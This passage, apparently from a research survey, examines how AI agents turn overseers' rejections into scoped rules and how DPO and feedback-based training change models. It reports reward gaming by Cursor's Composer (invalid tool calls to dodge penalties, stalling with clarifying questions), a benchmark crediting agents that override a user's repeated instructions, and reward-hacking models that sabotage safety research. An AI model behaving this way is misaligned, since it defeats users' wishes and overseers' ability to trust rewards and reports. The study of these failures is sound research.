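An agent can allow for mistakes by treating "the user misunderstood the code" as a possible reason for the edit. Suppose that, before seeing the edit, the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the user has changed the goal. Suppose also that the user would certainly make this edit if the goal had changed, and would have a 5% chance of making it by mistake if it hadn't. After seeing the edit, the agent should consider a changed goal and a mistake about equally likely. Running the tests can confirm that the edit conflicts with the original task, but it can't show whether the user still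 wants that task done.

SWE-Touch assumes the original task is still right and scores only whether the final code passes the tests. So an agent can succeed by overriding a user who has told it three times to leave the code alone, and it gets no credit for explaining the conflict and letting the user decide. With a real overseer, the agent should explain the conflict before it removes the edit, and it shouldn't store a preference based on that edit until the overseer has answered.

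## Turning a reason into a rule with the right scope

Once an agent has put a reason into words, it still has to decide where else the reason applies. Suppose the overseer deletes a draft that offers a new customer a repair for $400, and comments, "We can't quote prices, that's up to sales." The agent writes itself a rule to avoid repeating the mistake.

The rule may be too narrow or too broad. If it forbids only quoting prices to new customers, the agent may offer an existing customer a 10% discount next week, and the overseer will have to object to the same kind of mistake again. If it forbids mentioning any amount of money, the agent will stop quoting prices, but its next payment reminder will ask a customer to pay without saying how much.

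A rule that is too narrow is usually easier to notice than one that is too broad, because the mistake recurs and the overseer can object again. When a rule is too broad, the overseer sees a poor email, or no email, but not the rule behind it. So it often makes sense to start with a narrow rule and widen it after a second rejection. A broader rule is the better start when repeating the mistake even once would do serious harm. For example, if a quoted price binds the company, a few vague payment reminders do less harm than another quote.

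One rule can be both too broad and too narrow. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded 118 failures by agents that edited one person's notes, job applications and scripts over about six weeks. One fix was a guard that searched each command's text for dangerous phrases. It blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted a forbidden command. It also missed a command that discards uncommitted work, because an extra option came between two of the words it was looking for.

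The most common failure in that record was outdated documentation. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together, and then wrong counts of scripts turned up in the documentation. After a check on the counts, the documentation referred to scripts by their old names. Each time, a new form of the problem appeared within one to nine days. All of these corrections were made because the documentation should match the files, but each check covered only one kind of mismatch.

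### How TellOnce writes a rule

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns users' corrections into rules with an explicit scope. The system works alongside an existing coding agent and doesn't change the model's weights.

A language model first reads only the user's latest message and decides whether it might contain a correction worth keeping. If so, the model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected, what the user still accepts, and what the agent should do differently in future. It must support this interpretation with exact quotations from the user. It then writes down the behavior the user asked for, its scope, the conditions for applying it, and any exceptions.

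The user's wording often shows how long a rule should last. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a rule for the project, while "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires with the task. The system also compares each correction with the rules it already has. If a user who once asked for short answers says "be detailed this time", the system keeps the stored rule, but it revises the rule if the user says "from now on, be more detailed".

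Next, the system tries to turn the rule into a check. An ordinary program can check a word limit, but other rules need a language model to judge whether the agent complied. Suppose a user working on one project asks the agent to keep comments that explain workarounds there. The agent later edits a file in which a comment says the program retries once because an old proxy server closes idle connections. The check fails if the agent keeps the retry but deletes the explanation, and passes if the agent rewords the explanation. The check doesn't apply in other projects. If the system has no record of the original comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.

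Before using a check, the system generates three to nine test cases, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. If the check still fails after up to three rounds of revision, the agent gets the rule only as guidance. If the rule's meaning is unclear, the system leaves it inactive and neither shows it to the agent nor checks it.

Requiring the user's own words makes it harder for the system to invent reasons, but the system also learns nothing when the user denies a push without comment.

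Zhou and colleagues tested how well the system judges scope with 192 instructions, made by phrasing 24 recurring corrections in eight ways each. The system rejected all 48 instructions meant for a single task and put off a decision on all 24 that left unclear when they applied. It accepted 113 of the 120 that were meant to last. For 105 of the 120, two judges agreed that the extracted rule preserved the intended behavior, scope and condition. However, the phrasing of each instruction determined the right answer, so the test shows that the system can recognize a scope the user has stated. It gives little evidence of how well the system would infer one the user left out.

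### The gap between remembering and complying

An agent can store the right rule and still break it. To measure this, Zhou and colleagues examined 32 long transcripts of one user's work with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent's behavior conflicted with a correction. From these cases they built 19 tasks with 29 checks on whether the agent followed the user's preferences, and they removed those preferences from the prompts. Six models then attempted the tasks under five conditions.

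| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

In one example, a user complained that the agent had left debug files behind again. The memory system stored that the user prefers such files to be cleaned up, which is accurate but gives the agent no test to apply. A rule with a check instead applies whenever a task may create files, and has the system inspect the workspace for leftover files before the agent finishes.

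Agents that failed had often acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plans. Showing them only the relevant rules didn't help, so the length of the list was evidently not the problem. The last condition changes both the form of the rules and the checking, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. All the corrections came from one user, so the percentages might be quite different for someone else.

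Other recent tests found the same gap between knowing a rule and following it. In *ICLWorld* (2026), agents have to follow a user's rule while operating a computer or a robot. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of questions about the computer rules before acting. Overall, though, agents identified the rule and then failed to carry it out in 53–69% of cases. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents act on behalf of patients and sometimes need consent first. They read the instructions on consent in 76% of runs but still often broke them. Breaking rules didn't save the agents effort. Among runs that achieved everything the task required, those that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, and the rest took 56.

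This gap also makes it harder to infer the reason for a rejection. When an agent repeats a mistake after being corrected, it may have misunderstood the reason, or it may have had the right rule and not followed it. An agent that treats every repeated rejection as evidence against its rule will end up changing correct rules.

### What the rules did on new tasks

In Zhou and colleagues' main experiments, three simulated users corrected agents during learning tasks. Each user had a private list of preferences with conditions and exceptions. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and tested the systems on new tasks without further corrections. The table shows how often an output violated at least one applicable preference. ClawArena consists of long scenarios in which files change as the agent works, and MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. PGMem was the best of the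 competing memory systems.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text only | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 81.5% | 58.7% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 86.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5% | 36.5% | 16.8% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 12.6% |
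| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8% | 32.7% | 18.2% | 14.5% |

On the travel tasks, most of the improvement came from simply having well-written rules. On ClawArena, selecting and checking the rules reduced violations by another 17 to 20 points. Task scores hardly changed.

These figures call for caution for two reasons. First, GPT-6 Luna simulated the users, wrote the rules, checked the outputs during the task and scored them afterwards. The scorer didn't have the results of the checks, but it may miss the same errors as the checker, which would inflate TellOnce's score. Second, the score counts only preferences that apply to the task, so an agent that applied its rules everywhere might not lose any points. The experiments are therefore better evidence about rules that agents forget or ignore than about rules that are too broad.

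The simulated users are another limitation. Zhou and colleagues tested the simulator on real sessions from five researchers, using 357 moments when the researcher had corrected the agent and 433 when they hadn't. The simulator was much better at predicting when a researcher would object than what the objection would be. It identified 95.3% of the corrections and gave no feedback at 94.0% of the other moments, but its feedback matched the human-labelled preference behind the correction in only 66.8% of cases. In this test, the simulator had access to the researcher's history.

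TellOnce also helped with ordinary coding feedback. After learning from 60 of the SWE-Together tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68.2 on the other 49, up from 62.8, while GPT-5.6 Luna improved only from 57.6 to 58.2.

Two smaller tests suggest possible limits to the approach. In one, 19 of the 31 rules concerned things the system couldn't reliably judge from what it observed, so it could offer them only as guidance. In the other, as the library grew from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules that the system selected for a task fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. About 30% of the rules it selected from the larger library were irrelevant.

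### Who decides what becomes a rule

Many software projects keep their rules in a text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents read at the start of a session. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found such files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular code repositories. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to add to the file when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when a code review catches something the agent should have known. A second mistake is some evidence that the reason for the correction applies beyond one case.

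These files may not help agents much on average. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites earlier research in which automatically generated files did not improve task success and human-written ones improved it only marginally. But that research measured whether agents completed their tasks, and a rule about who may quote prices has a different purpose.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes a team that built its rules file largely from code-review comments. The engineer who receives a comment asks, "Would this mistake plausibly recur in a different context?" If so, the comment becomes a rule, recorded with its scope, rationale and a link to the original comment. The number of general rules grew from 5 to 18 in four weeks.

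One early rule, which required the agent to close every resource of a certain type after use, was too broad. A later rule, based on a reviewer's comment, forbade closing network clients from a shared factory because the factory manages them. Someone noticed the contradiction during a code review, and the team narrowed the first rule. This conflict was easy to resolve because the question had a factual answer. Documentation can't settle a conflict between preferences, such as when one manager wants formal emails and another wants friendly ones.

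The team tracked nine kinds of mistake, and none recurred in 74 "exposures" after the rules were added. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any later working session counts as an exposure, even if the agent had no chance to make the mistake. Only 4 of the 11 sessions were mainly about writing code. The team also didn't compare the agent with one that lacked the rules.

*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (Castle and Rubeck, 2026) proposes a stricter procedure, in which a rejection can't change the rules until a person has approved the rule it exemplifies. Whoever rejects the output supplies the correct one and explains what separates it from the tempting wrong one. An authorized operator then decides whether the existing rules already covered the case. If so, the agent repairs its code and the rules stay the same. Otherwise, the operator can approve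 a new rule, but only the "minimum general rule" that the case supports.

They illustrate this with a program that recommends cats. An owner with an allergy wants a large, fluffy, affectionate cat, and the program suggests a Persian, which breaks the allergy rule. In the made-up data, a Siberian has the same qualities and satisfies that rule. A rule against recommending Persians would be too narrow, and a rule to ignore the preferences of everyone with an allergy would be too broad. The approved rule is that a good match with the owner's preferences never overrides a hard rule, such as the one about allergies.

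In one test, GPT-5.4-mini rebuilt the program twice, once from eight approved cases and once from written rules derived from those cases. On 21 new cases, the first version passed 14 and the second passed 17, though with one run of each, the difference could be chance. Reviewers also had to reject rules about empty inputs and tags that the model had added before any approved case called for them. A model that writes its own rules may therefore go beyond the evidence, and a person who reads the rules can catch this.

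Approval takes the overseer's time, which TellOnce saves by acting on the user's words directly. Approving may also become a habit, as it has for many users who approve commands. An overseer who sees only "never mention amounts of money" might approve it without thinking. The agent could make the scope easier to judge by showing what the rule would change: "This would also remove the amount due from payment reminders. Is that right?"

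### What the reason adds to the rule

Zarzycki found that 74.0% of the instructions in the repositories' files gave no reason, and that only 10.8% of repositories cited an incident or other evidence for any instruction. Language models assigned these labels, so the figures are approximate. People who pass on a warning also tend to drop the reason and keep the "don't", which makes the warning sound like a prohibition.

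A reason helps the agent with cases that the rule's author didn't foresee. Suppose the rule is "don't quote prices" and the reason is that only sales may quote them. The rule alone seems to forbid forwarding a quote that the sales team has written, but an agent that knows the reason can forward it.

Training experiments support the idea that the reason affects the scope. Anthropic trained one model on documents that based preferences among cheeses on affordability, and another on documents that based the same preferences on pro-American values. It then trained both models on the same examples of those preferences. Each model generalized in line with the value it had learned. In other work, Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behavior were often insufficient alone, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions were better was among the most effective methods. In both cases the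 training changed the model's weights, so the results are only indirect evidence for writing a reason next to a rule. A direct test would give an agent the same rules with and without their reasons and count errors of scope. None of the studies of rule files described here did this.

A recorded reason can also show when a rule is no longer needed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It finished four of the tasks, and in three of them the failure didn't occur even without the fix. This is at most a hint, because there were three runs per condition and only one of these tasks tested the removal of a written rule. But the rules had grown from about 4,900 words to 15,100 in 41 days, and nothing showed when a rule had become obsolete. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made the mistake and setting a date to test the rule again.

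### Training a model on the limits of a rule

Developers can also train a rule into the model, where an overly broad scope may be harder to spot. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." They found that models that followed such an instruction where it applied also tended to follow it where it didn't, whether the instruction was in the prompt or trained into the model.

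The C3PO method expands the instruction into three sets of prompts. Suppose a user wants answers to specific Python questions to contain only code. GPT-4 writes in-scope prompts, such as a request for a basic queue class in Python. It also writes near-scope prompts, such as whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing. These work like near misses, because they look related to the instruction but it shouldn't affect their answers. Out-of-scope prompts, such as when the Haitian revolution began, come from an existing collection.

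For each in-scope prompt, the model answers and then revises its answer to follow the instruction. The two versions form a preference pair, with the revision preferred. For the other prompts, the model's original answer is the one to keep. Training minimizes the sum

*L* = *L*_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · *L*_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · *L*_SFT(near-scope)

The first term favors the revised answers over the originals. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, train the model to keep its original answers where the instruction doesn't apply.

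Stephan and colleagues tested 100 instructions on Mistral-7B. In the table, higher scores are better where the instruction applies, and lower scores are better where it doesn't.

| Method | Following the instruction where it applies | Change in behavior where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Instruction in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
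| Training on the preference pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

With C3PO, the model followed the instruction somewhat less well than with the simple prompt, but its other behavior changed much less. Without the last two terms, training on the same preference pairs also changed unrelated answers, so examples of where a rule applies were not enough to teach the model where it doesn't apply. The weakness of the design is that GPT-4 labeled which prompts were in scope and also scored most of the answers. If a user dislikes emojis in all work emails but GPT-4 judges the scope to be narrower, the model could learn the narrower rule and still get a good score.

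### Knowing that a rule doesn't apply and using it anyway

Newer models are better at recognizing when a preference is out of place, but Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) found in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* that these models often apply it anyway. They gave models a request and several stored preferences, some of which didn't suit the recipient or the task. When Gemma 4 31B only had to say which preferences applied, it correctly ruled out 99% of the unsuitable ones in one dataset. When it had to write the response, its answers still strongly reflected the unsuitable preferences, with an average leakage score of 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

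Jang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models and could still read off which preferences applied as the models prepared to write. They then had the models output their decisions first and the response second, in the same call. Most errors were wrong decisions that the response then followed. Ministral-3-8B ruled out 84% of unsuitable preferences when it only had to decide, but 19% when it also had to write a response. Models with extended reasoning had the same problem.

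To find out what had changed, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned toward applying each preference:

*s* = log *p*(apply) − log *p*(suppress)

Telling the model that it would have to write a response raised this score by 0.3 to 5.2 on average, depending on the model and dataset. An increase of 5.2 multiplies the odds of "apply" by about 175. When the second step was only to print "Task completed.", the score rose by at most 0.2 and sometimes fell. In almost every case, the model's ability to distinguish suitable from unsuitable preferences stayed about the same. So the models mostly still ranked the preferences correctly but were too ready to apply them.

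Subtracting the average shift from the score let Ministral-3-8B rule out 71% of the unsuitable preferences in the same dataset, up from 15%. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which an outside developer may not have. A simpler fix is to decide which preferences are suitable in a separate call and pass those decisions to the call that writes the response. For Gemma 4 31B, this reduced the leakage score in the first dataset from 9.44 to 1.06, and the responses reflected the suitable preferences just as well as before.

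These models applied rules too readily, while the agents in TellOnce's tests often ignored them. The kind of rule may explain the difference. A preference for jokes can affect any sentence the model writes, whereas deleting debug files is a separate step the agent has to remember after a long task. An email agent could therefore need a separate step before writing to decide which rules apply, and a check afterwards on whether it followed them.

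Deciding whether a preference applies in a separate call from the writing helped less when the model had to infer the preferences from earlier conversations instead of being given them as statements. Gemma 4 31B's leakage score fell only from 6.77 to 4.93, and the two smaller Ministral models did no better than when they decided and wrote in one call. An agent that has inferred its overseer's preferences from past rejections is closer to this case, and would probably benefit from writing each preference down as an explicit rule before deciding whether it applies.

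## Training model weights on rejected outputs

When an agent writes down a rule after a rejection, the overseer can read the rule and correct it. A developer can instead use the rejected output to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The model then becomes less likely to produce that output, but nobody has stated why it was wrong, so the overseer has no rule to check.

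### What direct preference optimization changes

The usual approach once required a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on preference pairs without one. For a pair with preferred output *y*⁺ and rejected output *y*⁻, direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes

loss = −log σ(*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)), where *r*(*y*) = β · log(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*))

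Here π(*y*) is the probability the model gives an output for this request, and π_ref(*y*) is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The quantity *r*(*y*) is positive if training has made the output more likely and negative if less likely. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *r*(*y*⁺) rises relative to *r*(*y*⁻).

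The gradient shows what one training step does:

gradient = −β · σ(*r*(*y*⁻) − *r*(*y*⁺)) · [∇log π(*y*⁺) − ∇log π(*y*⁻)]

Training moves the weights against this gradient. The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the preferred output, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected one. The σ factor scales both effects. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 if the model ranks the rejected output well above the preferred one, and approaches 0 if it ranks the preferred output well above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this factor.

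Nothing in the loss refers to any third output. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance to each of two drafts, and the overseer prefers the one without a price. (Real emails have far smaller probabilities.) Training could end in either of these ways:

| | Draft without a price | Draft with a price | All other drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| First possible result | 80% | 8% | 12% |
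| Second possible result | 20% | 2% | 78% |

Both results make the preferred draft ten times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same loss. In the second, the model has mostly learned to write something the overseer never saw. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the same point more generally, stating that the loss constrains the margin between two answers but not the probability of each answer or how the remaining probability is redistributed.

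Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a request changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. An overseer who would have deleted both drafts therefore teaches the model the same thing as one who would have sent both.

### How preferring "No" to "Never" can teach "Yes"

In practice, both outputs in a pair often become less likely during training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the preferred output's likelihood "likelihood displacement", and they found it even in a very simple setting. A model read a statement and answered in one word whether it agreed. They first gave the model some ordinary training on the preferred word, then applied DPO to one prompt with one pair of words. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged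 over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row is harmless because "yes" means the same as "Yes". In the other rows, some of the probability went to words that contradict the preferred one.

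This happens because of how a model picks words. It represents each word as a list of numbers and scores the word by how well that list matches the model's internal state. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the preferred word minus the rejected word. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first for disagreement and the second for mildness. If the preferred word is "No" (2, 1) and the rejected word is "Never" (3, −1), the difference is (−1, 2), so DPO pushes the state toward less disagreement and more mildness.

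| Word | Disagreement | Mildness | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 2 | 1 | −1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 0 |
| Never | 3 | −1 | −1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = −5 |
| Yes | −2 | 1 | −1 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = 4 |

In this example, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the probability of "Yes" the most. Subtracting "Never" from "No" largely cancels what the two words have in common, and what remains happens to match "Yes" better than "No". A person asked why someone preferred "No" to "Never" would assume that the answer should still be negative, but the subtraction largely removes that shared meaning. The example leaves out the changes that training also makes to the numbers representing each word.

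For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similarly the model represents the preferred and rejected answers. The higher the score, the more the preferred answer's probability fell. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict this drop. So the minimally revised pairs that made good training data in earlier experiments aren't necessarily the ones that cause it. But a near miss that would be ideal for teaching a person may be a poor example for DPO if the model represents both versions almost identically.

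### Refusals that made a model refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two answers to every request. If only one was a refusal, it was labeled preferred; otherwise a reward model chose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on new requests were similar.

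The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. The preference in those pairs concerned something other than whether to refuse, and lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of the preferred one. Training separately on pairs of two harmful answers also lowered the refusal rate.

Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar solved the problem. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer also solved it, though refusals rose less than with filtering. The models were small and dated from 2024. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless there.

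Later work has mostly tried to change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) introduced SquaredPO, which adjusts β separately for each output. If a preferred answer's probability falls to half its original value, its β doubles, which works against any further fall. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the original model's.

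| Passes through the data | Wins with DPO | Wins with SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

With DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with only 4.21% with SquaredPO. Preferred summaries still became less likely with SquaredPO, but by less than with DPO. SquaredPO clearly prevented damage from overtraining. But with a win rate of 51%, the model had hardly improved, so this is weak evidence that it learned what the people who chose the summaries wanted.

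Other remedies keep the preferred answer's probability from falling. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few words whose probability collapses, and adds a term that limits the collapse. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses a term like the one Razin and colleagues tested. With it, *r* stayed within 0.08 of zero for preferred answers while falling to −14.2 for rejected ones. The paper also cites a study in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple comparisons.

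Keeping the preferred answer's probability constant is only a partial solution, because all the probability that the rejected answer loses then goes to outputs that nobody judged.

### Learning from rejections alone

An overseer who deletes a draft usually doesn't supply a preferred one. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn only from its own wrong answers. A program checked the model's answers to 7,500 math problems, and training lowered the probability of the wrong ones without reinforcing the correct ones.

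| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on new problems from the same collection | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Trained only on correct answers | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Trained only on wrong answers | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| PPO, a standard method using both | 76.6% | 96.3% |

When a training step with this method lowers the probability of one token, it raises the score of every other token in proportion to the probability that token already had. Suppose an email agent is about to complete "We can repair it for …" and, treating each ending as one token for simplicity, gives "$400" a probability of 0.6, "$380" a probability of 0.3, and a referral to the sales team a probability of 0.1. If the overseer rejects "$400" because the agent should not quote a price, training still raises the score of "$380" three times as much as that of the referral,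 so the agent mostly learns to quote a different price.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that rejections are enough, because eliminating errors leaves the answers the model already finds plausible, and these are increasingly likely to be correct. That fits the math results, where the model could already solve nearly every problem within 256 attempts and a program rejected thousands of errors. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining existing knowledge and recommend it for models that start out strong. But an email agent that doesn't know the sales team's rule would have to propose many prices and have them rejected before it tried the referral, and an overseer won't delete that many drafts.

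### User reactions as rewards

Developers can get far more rejections by collecting them from everyone who uses a product. Qwen, Alibaba's language model team, did this with the company's engineers in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). A language model read 125,528 sessions with a coding assistant and labeled each user message as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous work. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

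Users of coding agents in SWE-chat pushed back more than twice as often. The engineers may have been easier to please, but the labeling instructions also explain part of the difference. They tell the model to choose "neutral" when in doubt, and they list reactions that it must not treat as a rejection or an approval:

- The user asks for something new.
- The user states a preference for the first time, such as which library to use.
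- The user corrects their own earlier mistake.
- The user adds background information or moves on to the next step.

If such messages were labeled as rejections, a model trained on them would learn to avoid work that nobody had objected to. The rules don't remove the problem entirely. They count "Help me change…" as an implicit rejection of the existing work, although a user may ask for a change because seeing the result gave them a new idea. They also count a message that contains both praise and criticism as negative.

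The labeling model also recorded whether the user's judgment was fair. If the assistant had done what the user asked and the user objected anyway, the model kept the label negative but marked it unreasonable, so that developers could give it less weight. It marked about 0.8% of the negative labels this way. The true share may be higher, because the model received only short summaries of the assistant's tool calls, which often would not have shown who was right.

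To form a preference pair, the assistant had to correct its work after a rejection and the user had to accept the correction. The team found about 79,000 clear and fair rejections but only 9,253 cases that could form a pair, so they used Span-KTO, which doesn't need pairs. It treats everything the assistant did in response to one message as a unit, makes approved units more likely and rejected ones less likely, and trains on neutral ones as ordinary text.

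Compared with ordinary training on the same sessions, Span-KTO raised the share of solved tasks from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal test. This is good evidence that users' reactions contain useful information. Giving rejected work no weight in ordinary training lowered the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because most steps in rejected work are fine.

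The labeling model also sorted the rejections by reason: 56.6% were errors in carrying out the task, 21.1% were misunderstandings, and 6.3% were cases where the assistant did more than the user had asked. But the training used only whether a reaction was positive, negative or neutral, so an assistant that changed the colors on a page without permission received the same kind of signal as one whose code crashed.

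### Fewer rejections without better work

Cursor, a coding tool, trains on live reactions. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

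0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) gives almost the same number of accepted suggestions as before, if programmers gave both models equally many opportunities. The model had evidently learned when to stay silent, which is useful to a programmer, but the figures don't show that it got better at working out what programmers wanted.

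In March 2026, Cursor described similar training for its coding agent, Composer, with a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. It also describes two ways the model avoided negative rewards without doing better work.

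In the first case, the training system discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it was not penalized for those failures. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. This behavior is harder to spot than the broken calls because asking is often the right response to an unclear rejection, and a single question looks the same whether the agent needs the answer or is putting off work that the user might reject.

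### When the same training has a different apparent reason

A model can also learn different things from the same output, depending on how the context explains it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

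Inoculation prompting uses this deliberately. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, and remove it afterwards. Two 2025 papers are titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model wrote in English, but still in capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues trained models on code that worked only for the tests provided, with prompts that asked for such code. In this and three other settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behavior and still learned most of the useful skills.

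*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) tested the idea with rewards instead of examples to copy. The model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then behaved badly elsewhere, such as by sabotaging safety research. With one added line that presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other bad behavior fell by 75–90%.

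Tan and colleagues suggest that the added instruction already makes the behavior likely, so training changes less about how the model behaves without it. The results could also fit a more complex explanation, in which the model infers a reason from its training, such as "I was rewarded because I am the kind of assistant that deceives people", and the instruction offers a better one, but they don't require it. All these experiments trained models toward a behavior, and none involved rejections. It therefore remains a guess that a denied push would teach a model less about pushes in general if the training prompt mentioned the release freeze.

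### Training on the reason itself

Developers can also train on an explanation of what was wrong with the output. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma et al., 2026) orders such methods by how much of the explanation they keep, from full written critiques to a single number.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) compared models trained to imitate answers with models trained to critique imperfect ones. The critique-trained models scored 4–10% higher across six tests of mathematical reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the critiques used for training, so some of the gain may come from a stronger model's knowledge of mathematics rather than from having reasons.

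Cursor uses written feedback to show the model where it went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that one bad step among hundreds barely affects the reward for a whole session. For a step that needs improvement, the developers therefore insert a short hint into the model's context. If the model called a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. With the hint, the model is less likely to call the wrong tool and more likely to call a valid one. Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the hint toward those it assigns with the hint, for that step only. Unlike DPO, this method specifies where the probability taken from the wrong tool should go.

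Cursor did not publish a comparison of results with and without the hints. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) compares a closely related method with training on scores alone. Models trained using feedback such as error messages learned from fewer attempts and became more accurate on programming, science and tool-use tasks.

In both methods, something outside the training step supplies the reason for a rejection, so the model only has to use it. If the hint is wrong, such as "run the tests first" when the user wanted a review, training will teach the wrong lesson just as efficiently as it would the right one.

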